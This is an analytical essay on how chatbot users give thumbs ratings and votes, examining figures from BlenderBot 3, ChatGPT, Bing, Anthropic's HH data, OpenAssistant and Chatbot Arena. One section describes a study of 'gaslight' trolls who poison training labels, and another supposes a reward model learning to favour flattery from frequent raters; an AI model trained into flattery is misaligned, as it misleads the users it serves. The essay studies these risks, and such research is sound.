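YouTube and Netflix both made rating easier by replacing five stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, but for different reasons. In September 2009, YouTube published a chart showing that five-star ratings far outnumbered every other rating. The company concluded that viewers used the stars to show approval and didn't rate videos they felt indifferent about. It switched to thumbs in 2010. Since viewers hardly used the middle of the scale, YouTube lost little by removing it.

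Netflix's ratings, by contrast, were among the least extreme of the 25 platforms that Schoenmueller and colleagues studied, so its members did use the middle of the scale. Netflix switched from stars to thumbs in 2017 mainly to collect more ratings. In its tests, thumbs attracted three times as many ratings as stars. Netflix also said that members mistook the stars for an average of other people's ratings, when they were a prediction of how much that member would like a title. Members tended to give documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watched the silly films more often.

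The change discarded information about how much people liked something, and in 2022 Netflix restored some of it by adding a double thumbs-up for titles that members loved. The tripling shows that an easier procedure can produce many more ratings. Netflix did not say how many of the additional ratings came from first-time raters, who would have spread the ratings over more people, and how many came from existing raters who now clicked more often.

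## BlenderBot 3: a public chatbot whose rating figures were published

On 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT's release, Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. It was a research demonstration, and Meta wanted to use the conversations and ratings to train a better version. The company later published the share of users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down at least once. The published figures for Google's coding assistant and Meta's later chatbot don't include this share.

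Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that each of the bot's messages had thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons. People who clicked thumbs-down could choose a reason (off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam-like or other) and explain the problem in their own words. A banner stayed on screen throughout, telling users that the bot had faults and that feedback could help fix them. A checkbox let people withhold a conversation from the data that Meta planned to release. According to the *BlenderBot 3* page on ParlAI, Meta's platform for dialogue research, the team recruited members of the public through advertisements and user studies.

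### One dataset, three feedback rates

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the conversations that people held between launch and 17 November 2022 and agreed to share. ("Organic" means that the participants were members of the public, not paid testers.) The bot sent about 2.76 million messages in these 227,637 conversations. They found that 31% of users gave at least one thumb rating, 19% of conversations contained at least one, and only about 4% of the bot's messages received one. Any of these three figures could be called "the feedback rate", although the largest is about eight times the smallest.

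The paper gives inconsistent figures for thumbs-up. Its text gives a rate of 2.6% of messages, which seems to be the figure for well-behaved conversations only. One table gives 2.26% for all conversations, and another lists 51,338 liked messages, which would be 1.9%. The counts are the best basis, because the paper's check on the quality of the ratings uses the same groups of messages. With the 55,798 thumbs-down included, the counts show that 3.9% of the bot's messages were rated. The split was close to even, with slightly more than half of the thumbs negative by the counts and slightly more than half positive by the percentages.

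These rates are high for a chatbot. Users of Google's Cider Chat rated 0.6% of turns, and hearts appeared on 0.1% of messages in the Meta AI chatbot. BlenderBot's users had come to try an experiment that displayed a banner about feedback, and many may have seen rating as part of it.

The 31% is also about three times what the 90-9-1 rule would predict, since under that rule only 10% of members contribute anything. The comparison favors BlenderBot for two reasons. The data include only people who agreed to share their conversations, and they may be more willing to click as well. Everyone who uses a chatbot is also already writing to it, so a click takes little extra effort, whereas forum members can read for years without typing a word. The 31% does not contradict the more important half of Nielsen's rule, which concerns how much of the total the most active 1% supply.

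### The missing distribution

Neither the paper nor the project page that Xu and colleagues published with the data reports how many thumbs each user gave. The full release contains over 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback, which is more than they analysed. It is de-identified, and the project page does not mention a pseudonym linking one person's conversations. If the data contain such a link, anybody could calculate how thumbs were distributed across users; otherwise, they could calculate only the distribution across conversations. Meta could group ratings by user, because one of its filters depended on doing so.

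About 43,000 conversations contained a thumb, so at most about 43,000 people gave one, and they averaged at least 2.5 thumbs each. Thumbs were also clustered in 19% of conversations, whereas about a third would have contained one if every message had had the same 3.9% chance of receiving a thumb, even if conversations varied widely in length.

Within those limits, very different distributions fit everything that Meta published. Suppose that 30,000 people gave the 107,136 thumbs. They might all have given three or four each, or 300 of them might have given 100 each, spread over twenty conversations, while the others gave two or three. In the second case, 1% of raters would have given 28% of the thumbs, and the effective number of raters would be about 3,600.

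### The figures at launch

Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, added a note to the company's announcement on 8 August 2022, three days after the demonstration opened. She wrote that people had already held 70,000 conversations with the bot and that 25% of participants had given feedback.

| | First days (note of 8 August) | 5 August to 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Users who gave feedback | 25% | 31% |
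| Messages flagged as nonsensical | 1.36% | 0.97% |
| Messages flagged as off-topic | 1.0% | 0.78% |
| Messages flagged as inappropriate | 0.11% | 0.08% |

The figures do not establish that more people rated as time went on or that they complained less, because the samples differ. The later figures cover only people who had agreed to share their data, while the note's figures are not limited in this way. A longer period also gives each user more chances to click at least once, which raises the share of users who have rated even if nobody's habits change. The note is also unclear about whether the 260,000 messages behind its percentages are all the messages in some sample or only those that the raters had seen.

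In the announcement's passage on earlier tests, Meta AI reported that 1.1% "of users" had flagged responses as incorrect or nonsensical and 1.2% as off-topic. These are almost certainly percentages of messages. They closely match the later message rates, and as percentages of users they would be strangely low for a system in which a quarter of participants gave feedback and about half of all thumbs ratings were negative.

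### Did other people agree with the thumbs?

Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge samples of the bot's messages as good or bad. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided its label.

| User's reaction | Messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| No thumb | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
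| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

Both kinds of thumb were informative, but a thumbs-down was more informative than a thumbs-up. Crowdworkers approved of liked messages only 7 percentage points more often than messages with no thumb. They still approved of about 49% of disliked messages, 34 points below the rate for unrated ones. The 49% is an average over the four kinds of complaint, weighted by their frequency.

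A user may be right even when a crowdworker disagrees. The crowdworker can tell whether a reply makes sense but not whether it answered what the user had in mind, and the company presumably wants to please the user. Xu and colleagues also point out that some disagreement arises because the task is difficult.

If the samples were representative, the table also shows that users reacted more often to bad messages. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 6.8% of the messages that crowdworkers would call bad and to about 3.3% of those crowdworkers would call good. Even so, only about 6% of the bad messages received a thumbs-down. Similar selection made Amazon's ratings and the hotel reviews that Karaman studied too favourable, but it had the opposite effect on BlenderBot's ratings. Only 48% of its thumbs were positive, although crowdworkers approved of 83% of its messages, so the thumbs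 made the chatbot look much worse than crowdworkers found it.

### Ratings from people who were trying to provoke the bot

Some of BlenderBot's visitors insulted it or tried to make it say something offensive. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. They counted 60,128 adversarial conversations, or 26% of the total (the paper's summary gives a figure of about 30% of participants). They admit that the threshold is fairly arbitrary. A conversation of fewer than 20 messages exceeds it with a single flagged message, and lowering it to 1% would make 47% of conversations adversarial.

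People in adversarial conversations rated messages less often. They gave a thumbs-up to 1.5% of the bot's messages and a thumbs-down to 1.6%, compared with 2.6% and 2.4% in standard conversations, according to the paper's percentages, which are somewhat higher than its counts imply. Adversarial conversations therefore contained 29% of the bot's messages but only about 20% of the thumbs ratings.

Most of the adversarial users' ratings also seem to have been sincere. Crowdworkers agreed with their complaints about nonsense and irrelevance slightly more often than with other users'. Their likes were weaker evidence, since crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of liked messages and 76.6% of unrated ones in adversarial conversations, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 7 points in standard conversations. Crowdworkers also disagreed more often when adversarial users called a message inappropriate,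 judging 50% of those messages good, compared with 44% for other users.

Publicity affected who used the chatbot. Before the launch, Meta tested the system with a small group recruited through advertisements, who were much less adversarial and talked less about divisive politics than the later public users. After the news coverage began, many conversations were about politics, Facebook, or Meta and its chief executive. A model trained on conversations from those months learned partly from people who came because of the coverage.

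### Building the reward model

Xu and colleagues trained a classifier as their reward model, to predict whether people would judge a message good or bad given its conversation. The labels came mainly from users, who gave 94,428 thumbs, and crowdworkers, who made 22,928 judgements. The paper does not explain why the number of thumbs is lower than the 107,136 in the counts. They tested each version of the classifier on messages that all three crowdworkers had judged the same way.

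| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% |
| Users' thumbs, after removing unreliable users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' judgements | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' judgements and filtered thumbs | 89.2% |

The thumbs were numerous and easy to collect, but each one added little to the model's accuracy. A model trained on fewer than 2,000 crowdworker judgements alone was more accurate than one trained on roughly 80,000 thumbs (82.5% against 80.7%). Adding the thumbs to those judgements improved accuracy by more than a percentage point, but once there were 19,000 judgements, the thumbs added almost nothing.

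However, the test favours the model trained on crowdworkers' opinions, because it measures how well a model predicts those opinions. Xu and colleagues did not test which version better predicted what users would like, which matters more if the aim is to serve users.

### Helpers and trolls

The method for removing unreliable users came from an earlier study by the same group. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how a model can learn from a public that includes both helpers, who give honest labels, and trolls, who deliberately give false ones. They used a task with known answers, deciding whether a sentence is safe or toxic. They simulated users who each supplied about ten labelled sentences, 200 in all, with half the data from helpers and half from trolls.

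For every filter, the researchers first split the data into several parts, train a model on all but one part, and use it to predict the labels in the part they left out. They repeat this until every label has a prediction. They can then delete each label that contradicts its prediction, delete everything from any user whose labels contradict the predictions too often, or do both. The table gives the error of the final model on 1,000 correctly labelled sentences.

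| | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Delete suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Delete suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Delete both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Deleting all of a user's labels worked less well than deleting single labels, because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels and there was little data to spare. Doing both came close to the best possible result. The researchers therefore claim that looking at a person's whole record beats looking at each label separately, though the benefit came from combining the two.

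Gaslight trolls wrote only toxic sentences, worded to be hard for a model to detect, and always labelled them safe. Against these trolls, each of the three filters made the model worse than using no filter. Ju and colleagues consider this a realistic threat and left it unsolved. The filters also made the model slightly worse when there were no trolls, because they deleted some honest labels.

The researchers also tried their approach on real BlenderBot conversations. Crowdworkers marked which of 527 messages written by users were poor, and the researchers tested whether a score could pick these out. For each message x, the score was

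score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × (average of f over the same user's other messages),

where f is a safety classifier's estimate of how acceptable a message is, and α sets how much the message itself counts against the user's record. Including the record identified poor messages more accurately. That is evidence that people who write one hostile message tend to write others. It does not show that the method can catch dishonest thumbs, because the users' thumbs played no part in the test.

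For their reward model, Xu and colleagues used the version that discards all of a user's thumbs ratings if the share that contradicts the predictions is above a chosen threshold.

This filter does nothing to limit frequent raters and could even increase their influence. Suppose it discards anyone who contradicts the predictions more than half the time, and that an honest user contradicts them one time in five. An honest user who has given only one rating has a 20% chance of being discarded, because a single contradiction puts them over the threshold. An honest user who has given 20 ratings would need at least 11 contradictions, which happens by chance less than once in a thousand cases. The honest people whom the filter removes are therefore mostly occasional raters.

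The predictions also come from the pooled thumbs, in which frequent raters count most. If frequent raters like flattery and most other people don't, the model will learn to predict approval of flattery, and a user who consistently marks it down will look like a troll. The filter cannot distinguish bad faith from an unusual opinion, or from one that is common among people who seldom rate. A per-user cap limits the number of ratings regardless of what they are. Meta's data may not have had this problem, but the published figures do not show how many users the filter removed or how often those users had rated.

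### From 85% to 94%

The researchers mainly used the reward model to label the 96% of messages that no user had rated. They trained the chatbot to imitate the messages labelled good. For those labelled bad, they used a method called the Cringe loss, which compares each word of the message with another word to which the chatbot gave a high probability in that position, and makes the word from the bad message less probable.

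In trials on a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, training directly on users' thumbs ratings hardly helped. The share of replies that Meta's reward model rated as good rose from 83.3% for the original chatbot to 85.1%, and training on the bot's old messages without any labels produced half of that gain (84.2%). Training a reward model on the thumbs ratings alone and using it to label every message raised the share to 89.5%. A reward model that also learned from crowdworkers and safety datasets raised it to 90.4%. A small set of clicks therefore had much more influence once a reward model extended them to conversations in which nobody had clicked. These scores are not independent evidence of quality, because the reward model that awarded them also supplied some of the training labels.

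The full-sized chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, went through three rounds of this training. As further safeguards, Xu and colleagues discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages, required the reward model to be more than 80% confident in its labels, and wrote rules to catch repetition and missing punctuation. Crowdworkers then judged replies from the old and new versions in 213 conversations that had not been used to train the reward model. They rated 85.3% of the original version's replies as good, compared with 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third.

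Thumbs ratings contributed to that gain, but the experiment cannot show how much, because the reward model was also trained on crowdworkers' labels and the later rounds added filters and rules. The judges came from the same kind of paid workforce that supplied the most useful labels. All 213 conversations had earlier messages that the researchers considered safe.

Meta also ran both versions in the public demonstration and counted thumbs in 957 conversations. BlenderBot 3x received a thumbs-up on 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for the original, and a thumbs-down on 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. If these conversations were as long as the earlier ones and divided evenly between the two versions, BlenderBot 3x received about 200 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, and the original about 120 and 95. The difference of 15 thumbs-down could easily be due to chance. The difference in thumbs-up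 is probably real if each came from a different person, but the counts are small enough that a few enthusiastic users who clicked on every message could have produced much of it.

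## ChatGPT's first raters, and how its users have changed since

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after the last of the BlenderBot conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed. Within five days it had more than a million registered users. The interface had rating buttons from the start, and Cooper and Zafiroglu describe a contest, open until the end of December, in which people who wrote in about risks and harms could win $500 in OpenAI API credits. Those credits are worth most to software developers, so the contest probably appealed most to the kind of people already using ChatGPT.

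Early buyers can set a product's reputation before other customers arrive. Whether ChatGPT's first raters had a similar influence depends on who they were, whether their ratings were used to train a model, and how much those ratings could still matter now that ChatGPT has several hundred million more users.

### The survey of May 2023

Six months after ChatGPT's launch, Cooper and Zafiroglu, of the Australian National University, surveyed its users about their feedback habits. They posted the survey on their own social media accounts, on forums popular with programmers and AI enthusiasts (GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenAI's community forum) and on a chat server for ChatGPT users. To reach people outside those groups, they also recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Prolific participants had to be fluent in English and first answered two screening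 questions, about using chatbots and submitting feedback.

The final sample had 526 respondents.

| Type of feedback | Had ever given it | Of these, gave it at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 400 (76.0%) | 53.3% |
| Rating of a regenerated answer | 331 (62.9%) | 47.4% |
| Written comment | 152 (29.0%) | 26.4% |

The researchers were looking for people who had given feedback, so the 76% is not a feedback rate for ChatGPT. It also relies on people's memories of what they had done. In Meta's logs, by contrast, 31% of BlenderBot users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once.

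Daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs. Cooper and Zafiroglu measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and got 0.166. Squared, that means how often people used ChatGPT accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in whether they had ever clicked a thumb. Some of the link exists simply because daily users have many more chances to click at least once. The strongest association in the survey was between using the thumbs and rating a regenerated answer (V = 0.319). People who had done one were much more likely to have done the other, so the two channels probably drew on many of the same people.

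Respondents who had used AI, machine-learning or data-science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment (V = 0.154). The researchers found no significant link between using the thumbs buttons and a person's gender, age, region or background in AI. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had screened people partly on whether they gave feedback. That left few non-raters to compare, and the screening could have removed any difference between raters and everyone else.

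Only 78 non-raters explained why they had not rated. The most common reason, given by 27, was that they did not know about the option. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and felt no need to rate, which fits the extremity bias found in product reviews. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing.

Cooper and Zafiroglu say that their sample does not statistically represent ChatGPT's users, or even the users who gave feedback. More than half of the respondents lived in continental Europe and 4.5% in North America. About 77% were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI tools before ChatGPT. They were early adopters, since surveys that spring found that only about 15% of American adults had tried ChatGPT.

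The survey did not count ratings either, so it cannot show how unequally people gave them. If "daily" means 30 occasions a month, "a few times a week" 13 and "once a week" four, the 12% of respondents who used ChatGPT daily accounted for about 37% of all occasions of use in the sample. If they were as likely as other users to leave a rating each time, they would have accounted for a similar share of the occasions with a rating. These broad categories hide the extremes of use, because one "occasion" could be a single question or an afternoon's work.

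### From early clicks to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and states that the model's training included "feedback submitted by ChatGPT users". That feedback included reports of wrong answers, which Cooper and Zafiroglu say helped to train GPT-4's reward models.

GPT-4 launched 104 days after ChatGPT, so any ChatGPT feedback that went into GPT-4 before its release came from people who had joined in the first three and a half months. OpenAI's usage records describe this group better than the survey does, and they suggest that about 80% of active users with classifiable names had typically masculine ones.

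How much early adopters skewed GPT-4 depends on the kind of feedback they gave. A wrong date is wrong whoever reports it, so their tastes matter less for factual errors than for judgements about tone. Their interests could still matter, because people can only report errors in answers to questions they ask. A group with many programmers, for example, will find many errors in code and few in advice on infant feeding.

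OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers on the company's internal tests. OpenAI did not separate the effect of user feedback from that of other changes.

### A different crowd

Chatterji and colleagues, a group of OpenAI staff and academic economists, used OpenAI's records to track personal ChatGPT accounts from the product's launch to summer 2025. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025.

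| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 451 million (June 2024) | 2,627 million (June 2025) |
| Messages unrelated to work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
| Messages asking for technical help | 12% (July 2024) | about 5% (July 2025) |
| Active users with masculine names | about 80% (first months) | 48% (June 2025) |

The researchers inferred gender from first names and left out names they could not classify, so the last row is an estimate. In January 2024, more than a year after the launch, only 37% of users with classifiable names had feminine ones, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the share was over half by the first quarter of 2026.

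Other differences have narrowed too. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in almost every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English. Cooper and Zafiroglu's Prolific recruits had to be fluent in English.

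These figures describe users or messages, not raters. New users who never rate a response change the user base without affecting the ratings. Early users also still account for more of ChatGPT's usage than their number of accounts would suggest. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by the quarter in which they joined and found that earlier groups consistently sent more messages per weekly user than later ones. The first group sent somewhat fewer messages during 2023, but its usage then rose, and by mid-2025 it was sending more than ever.

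Early adopters' higher average message count is partly due to survivorship, since the average covers only people active in a given week and leaves out those who lost interest. But if people rate messages at a similar rate, early adopters who stayed still give more ratings each than people who joined last month. Users' growing activity adds to this difference, as OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

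### How long an early rating lasts

An early adopter can go on rating for years, but in the interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, users could not change a rating after submitting it. Whether ratings from the first months still matter depends on what the company does with its old data and how fast new data arrives.

A company that trains each reward model on every rating it has ever collected, with equal weight, will still train mostly on recent ratings if the number of ratings grows fast enough. ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold between June 2024 and June 2025. If ratings grew in step with messages, and had always grown at that pace, those more than a year old would make up 1/5.8 of the pool in June 2025, or about 17%. Ratings from before GPT-4's release would make up about 2%.

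When growth slows, old ratings make up a larger share of the pool. If the volume had stayed at its June 2025 level for another year, ratings more than a year old would have made up about 36% of the pool by June 2026. User numbers have grown more slowly since mid-2025 than in the year before, so a company that never discards ratings would have a larger share of old ones.

The ratings are also older in some subjects than in others. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5%, but because the total rose, the number of technical messages still grew from roughly 54 million a day in mid-2024 to 130 million a year later, an increase of only about 2.4 times. By the same arithmetic, some 40% of the ratings on technical answers would be more than a year old, against 17% overall. If the reward model scores each kind of conversation separately, the first raters' preferences would last longest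 in the subjects they cared about most. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical messages grew slowly partly because much programming work has moved from ChatGPT to coding tools.

Deleting the old ratings would not necessarily remove their effect. If a company builds a new model by continuing to train an earlier one, or by training it on the earlier one's answers, the new model starts with whatever habits the old ratings encouraged. Reinforcement learning helps preserve those habits by penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point. Newer users may also be unable to rate against these habits, because they can rate only the answers they receive. When both answers in a side-by-side comparison share a habit, a user's choice between them doesn't show whether the user likes it.

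New ratings would outweigh the old ones if the company trained only on recent ratings and started from a model that had not learned from the old ones, or if it deliberately showed users a wide enough range of answers. The new raters would also have to differ from the early adopters, which is less likely if people who disliked the first versions have left.

### What OpenAI has published about heavy users and thumbs

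OpenAI could measure how concentrated ChatGPT's use is, because the records that Chatterji and colleagues used include the number of messages each user sent each day. The researchers published totals, cohorts and averages, but no share for the most active 1% or 10%. Their figures of 18 billion messages a week and 700 million users give a mean of about 26 messages per user per week, which would be the same whether everyone sent 26 or a small minority sent nearly all of them. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated collection with figures to September 2026, breaks messages down by topic, country, age group and type of name, but it also seems to include no share for the heaviest users.

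The researchers corrected for heavy use in part of their analysis. They drew two samples from about 130,000 users. One had 1.58 million messages and counted each person in proportion to how much they wrote, while the other included at most six messages per person. They used this per-user cap to describe what people do with ChatGPT, not to train a model.

The study also includes rare data on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in an appendix that tests an automatic classifier of user satisfaction. The researchers sampled one conversation in 10,000 from June 2024 to June 2025 and kept the answers that users had both rated and followed with another message. Of the about 60,000 answers that remained, 86% had a thumbs-up.

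They did not calculate a feedback rate, but their figures can be used to estimate one roughly. If growth was steady, users sent about 450 billion messages over the year, and a sample of one in 10,000 conversations would contain about 45 million messages. The 60,000 rated answers would then be about 0.13% of the messages in the sample, close to the 0.1% of messages that received a heart in Meta's chatbot. The true rate is higher, because the count leaves out ratings that ended a conversation.

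Scaled up, the sample represents about 600 million rated answers in a year, or fewer than two for each of the roughly 350 million people using ChatGPT each week midway through that year. Even if the omitted ratings would double that total, someone who rated one answer a day would have given about a hundred times the average. With an average this low, a person can become a frequent rater without unusual enthusiasm.

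The researchers did not break down the 60,000 ratings by user, and their sample would have revealed little about frequent raters if they had. Someone who rated answers in 200 conversations would have only about a 2% chance of appearing in it, and would then almost always appear once, just like someone who had rated a single answer. To find frequent raters, OpenAI would have to sample users and count all their ratings.

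The 86% is hard to interpret. A little under half of BlenderBot's thumbs ratings were positive, so the balance varies between products. Leaving out ratings that ended a conversation could bias the figure either way, since it drops both people who clicked thumbs-down and gave up and people who clicked thumbs-up and left content. The classifier's results offer some support for the positive ratings. After a thumbs-up, it labeled the user's next message satisfied 9.5 times as often as dissatisfied, while after a thumbs-down the two labels were about equally common. But the classifier agreed with human judges only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the judges hardly agreed with one another (0.20).

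### Bing's 71%

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to "a select set of people in over 169 countries" (Microsoft, *The new Bing & Edge*). After a week, the company announced that feedback had been mostly positive, with "71% of you giving the AI-powered answers a thumbs up" (quoted by Search Engine Roundtable in *Microsoft*, 2023). Thurrott's *Microsoft Acknowledges Feedback on its New Bing AI Chatbot* and Knight's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days of testing* both reported this as 71% of users.

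Taken literally, Microsoft's 71% figure would mean that seven in ten testers clicked thumbs-up within a week, compared with BlenderBot's 31% participation in more than three months. Microsoft probably meant 71% of the people who rated an answer, or 71% of the ratings. If, for example, 5% of testers rated an answer and 71% of those gave a thumbs-up, that would be fewer than 4% of all testers. If Microsoft was counting clicks, a small number of enthusiasts could have supplied most of them. Some testers were heavy users, since Microsoft reported chat sessions lasting two hours.

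The testers were also unusually keen. Millions of people were still on the waiting list, so most of those with access had signed up early for a search engine's new feature. The announcement gave neither the number of raters nor the number of ratings, so the 71% does not show how many people liked the new Bing, or even how many gave Microsoft feedback.

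## Volunteer and paid preference datasets whose raters can be counted

Unlike Microsoft and OpenAI, researchers who release their ratings as a dataset usually report how many people gave them, and a few also report how unequally those people contributed. These raters differ from typical users of a commercial chatbot. Some were paid, some volunteered for a project they believed in, and others voted while trying new models for free on a website.

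### Paid workers: about 20 people and 80% of the data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant on the choices of paid crowdworkers. The workers came mainly from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They chatted with a language model that offered two answers at each turn, and picked the more helpful answer or, when the job was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.

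The researchers assessed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had together produced about 80% of the data. They read these workers' conversations, kept the workers who wrote varied and sophisticated ones, and continued working with them for the rest of the project. The effective number of raters at that point was at most about 31, which assumes that the 20 split their 80% equally and everyone else contributed a tiny amount each.

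The share may have changed by the end of the project. The company kept its prolific workers, which would preserve the concentration, but it also hired people through the freelancing site Upwork. The same paper gives another figure of about 80%, for the part of the finished data that came from Mechanical Turk. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 143 users for the Anthropic dataset. Bai and colleagues report about 162,000 comparisons, so the average worker made more than 1,100.

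With so few people, individual habits matter. If the 20 contributed equally, a habit shared by five of them would appear in a fifth of the data. Bai and colleagues noticed, for example, that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The researchers had not expected the workers to check facts. They had chosen them expecting that people who write well would also judge well. When the researchers later compared their own labels with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, the two agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

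### Volunteers: OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was a crowdsourced project to build an open chatbot. Its volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations, then rated and ranked each other's messages. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), more than 13,500 people contributed, and the dataset contains 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. The average is about 34 ratings per volunteer, but a chart of contributions shows that a small number of "power users" supplied a significant part of the dataset. The text gives no figure for their share. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the data probably over-represent the values and interests of the most engaged people, and they leave the effect on a trained model to future research.

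The website encouraged people to contribute a lot by giving them points for each task, levels to rise through, and daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. A reply earned more points if other volunteers ranked it highly and could lose points if they voted it down, so frequent raters could influence what others wrote before anyone trained a model on the results. Several people ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with a voting rule. No one person decided an outcome, but the same frequent raters could still rank many of the sets.

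A survey on the project's chat server drew 270 responses. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to respond, so the survey probably describes the people who contributed the most data better than the rest.

### Casual voters: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". By 21 January 2024, 90,051 users had cast 243,329 votes, an average of 2.7 each. Chiang and colleagues did not publish how the votes were distributed among users. As with ChatGPT's thumbs, a few people could have voted far more than the rest despite the low average.

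*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) later showed how votes were distributed among voters. It used the site's public log for May 2023 to August 2024, which replaces each voter's internet address with a coded identifier. The log holds 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 identifiers. Among the 1.26 million votes on models whose versions never changed, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22%. That is an average of between 55 and 70 votes each, compared with about 2.5 for the other identifiers.

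On van Mierlo's health sites the top 1% wrote 74% of the posts, but his figures include members who never posted, while everyone in the Arena log voted at least once. Internet addresses also don't reliably identify individual people. Someone who votes at home, at work and on a phone appears as three light voters, and a university whose students share an address can appear as one very heavy voter. The true concentration could therefore be higher or lower than 22%.

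Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge the same models more harshly as time passes, and the top 1% turned out to matter little to the answer. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Without the top 1%, it rose by 1.65. The overall level hardly moved either. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of all these votes and 16.7% of those left after removing the top 1%, which implies that the heaviest voters chose it about 18% or 19% of the time. They cast more than a fifth of the votes and shifted the result by less than half a point, because their opinions were close to everybody else's. (They may have seen a different mix of models, which this arithmetic ignores.)

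Experience did make some difference. Among votes cast in the same month, those from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to be "both are bad". People who stayed for more than a month also became harsher, by 1.9 points a month. Yet throughout 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often as before, so their ranking of the models held steady even as their standard for an acceptable answer rose. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down according to whether they find an answer acceptable, so a loyal user's thumbs-down may reflect a higher standard in the second year than in the first.

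Newer Arena data do not seem to allow the same count of voters. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes the latest public release as 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 but does not give the number of voters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) treats every vote as a separate user because its Arena data do not identify voters, and it acknowledges that one person may have cast several votes.

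### 3D Arena and its "super voters"

*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a similar site for models that turn a picture into a 3D object. Its voters log in with an account on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the site can count accounts instead of addresses. By 30 May 2025, 8,096 users had cast 123,243 votes, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2.

| Votes cast | Share of users | Users (approx.) |
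|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 61.6% | 4,987 |
| 11 to 50 | 34.7% | 2,809 |
| More than 50 | 3.7% | 300 |

Ebert concludes that the site has broad engagement and that its votes are not concentrated among a few "super voters". The table cannot support this conclusion because it shows the number of people in each bracket, not the number of votes they cast.

The 300 heaviest voters cast at least 51 votes each, which makes at least 15,300 in all, or 12% of the total. Their share could have been as high as 66% if everyone else voted as little as the published figures allow. In that case, the middle bracket would have cast 11 votes each, or 30,899 in all. Most people in the lowest bracket would have voted once, but about 940 of them would have cast 8 votes, because the median across all users was 8. That bracket's total would have been about 11,600. Everyone outside the top bracket would then have cast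 about 42,500 votes, leaving roughly 80,800 for the top 300. That is an average of about 270 each, or less than one a day over the site's first year.

Neither extreme is likely. If the lowest bracket averaged 5 votes and the middle one 20, the top 3.7% would have cast about a third of the total. At the 66% extreme, the effective number of raters would be below 700. Ebert may be right about the super voters, and could show it by adding up the votes in each bracket, since the site records which account cast each vote.

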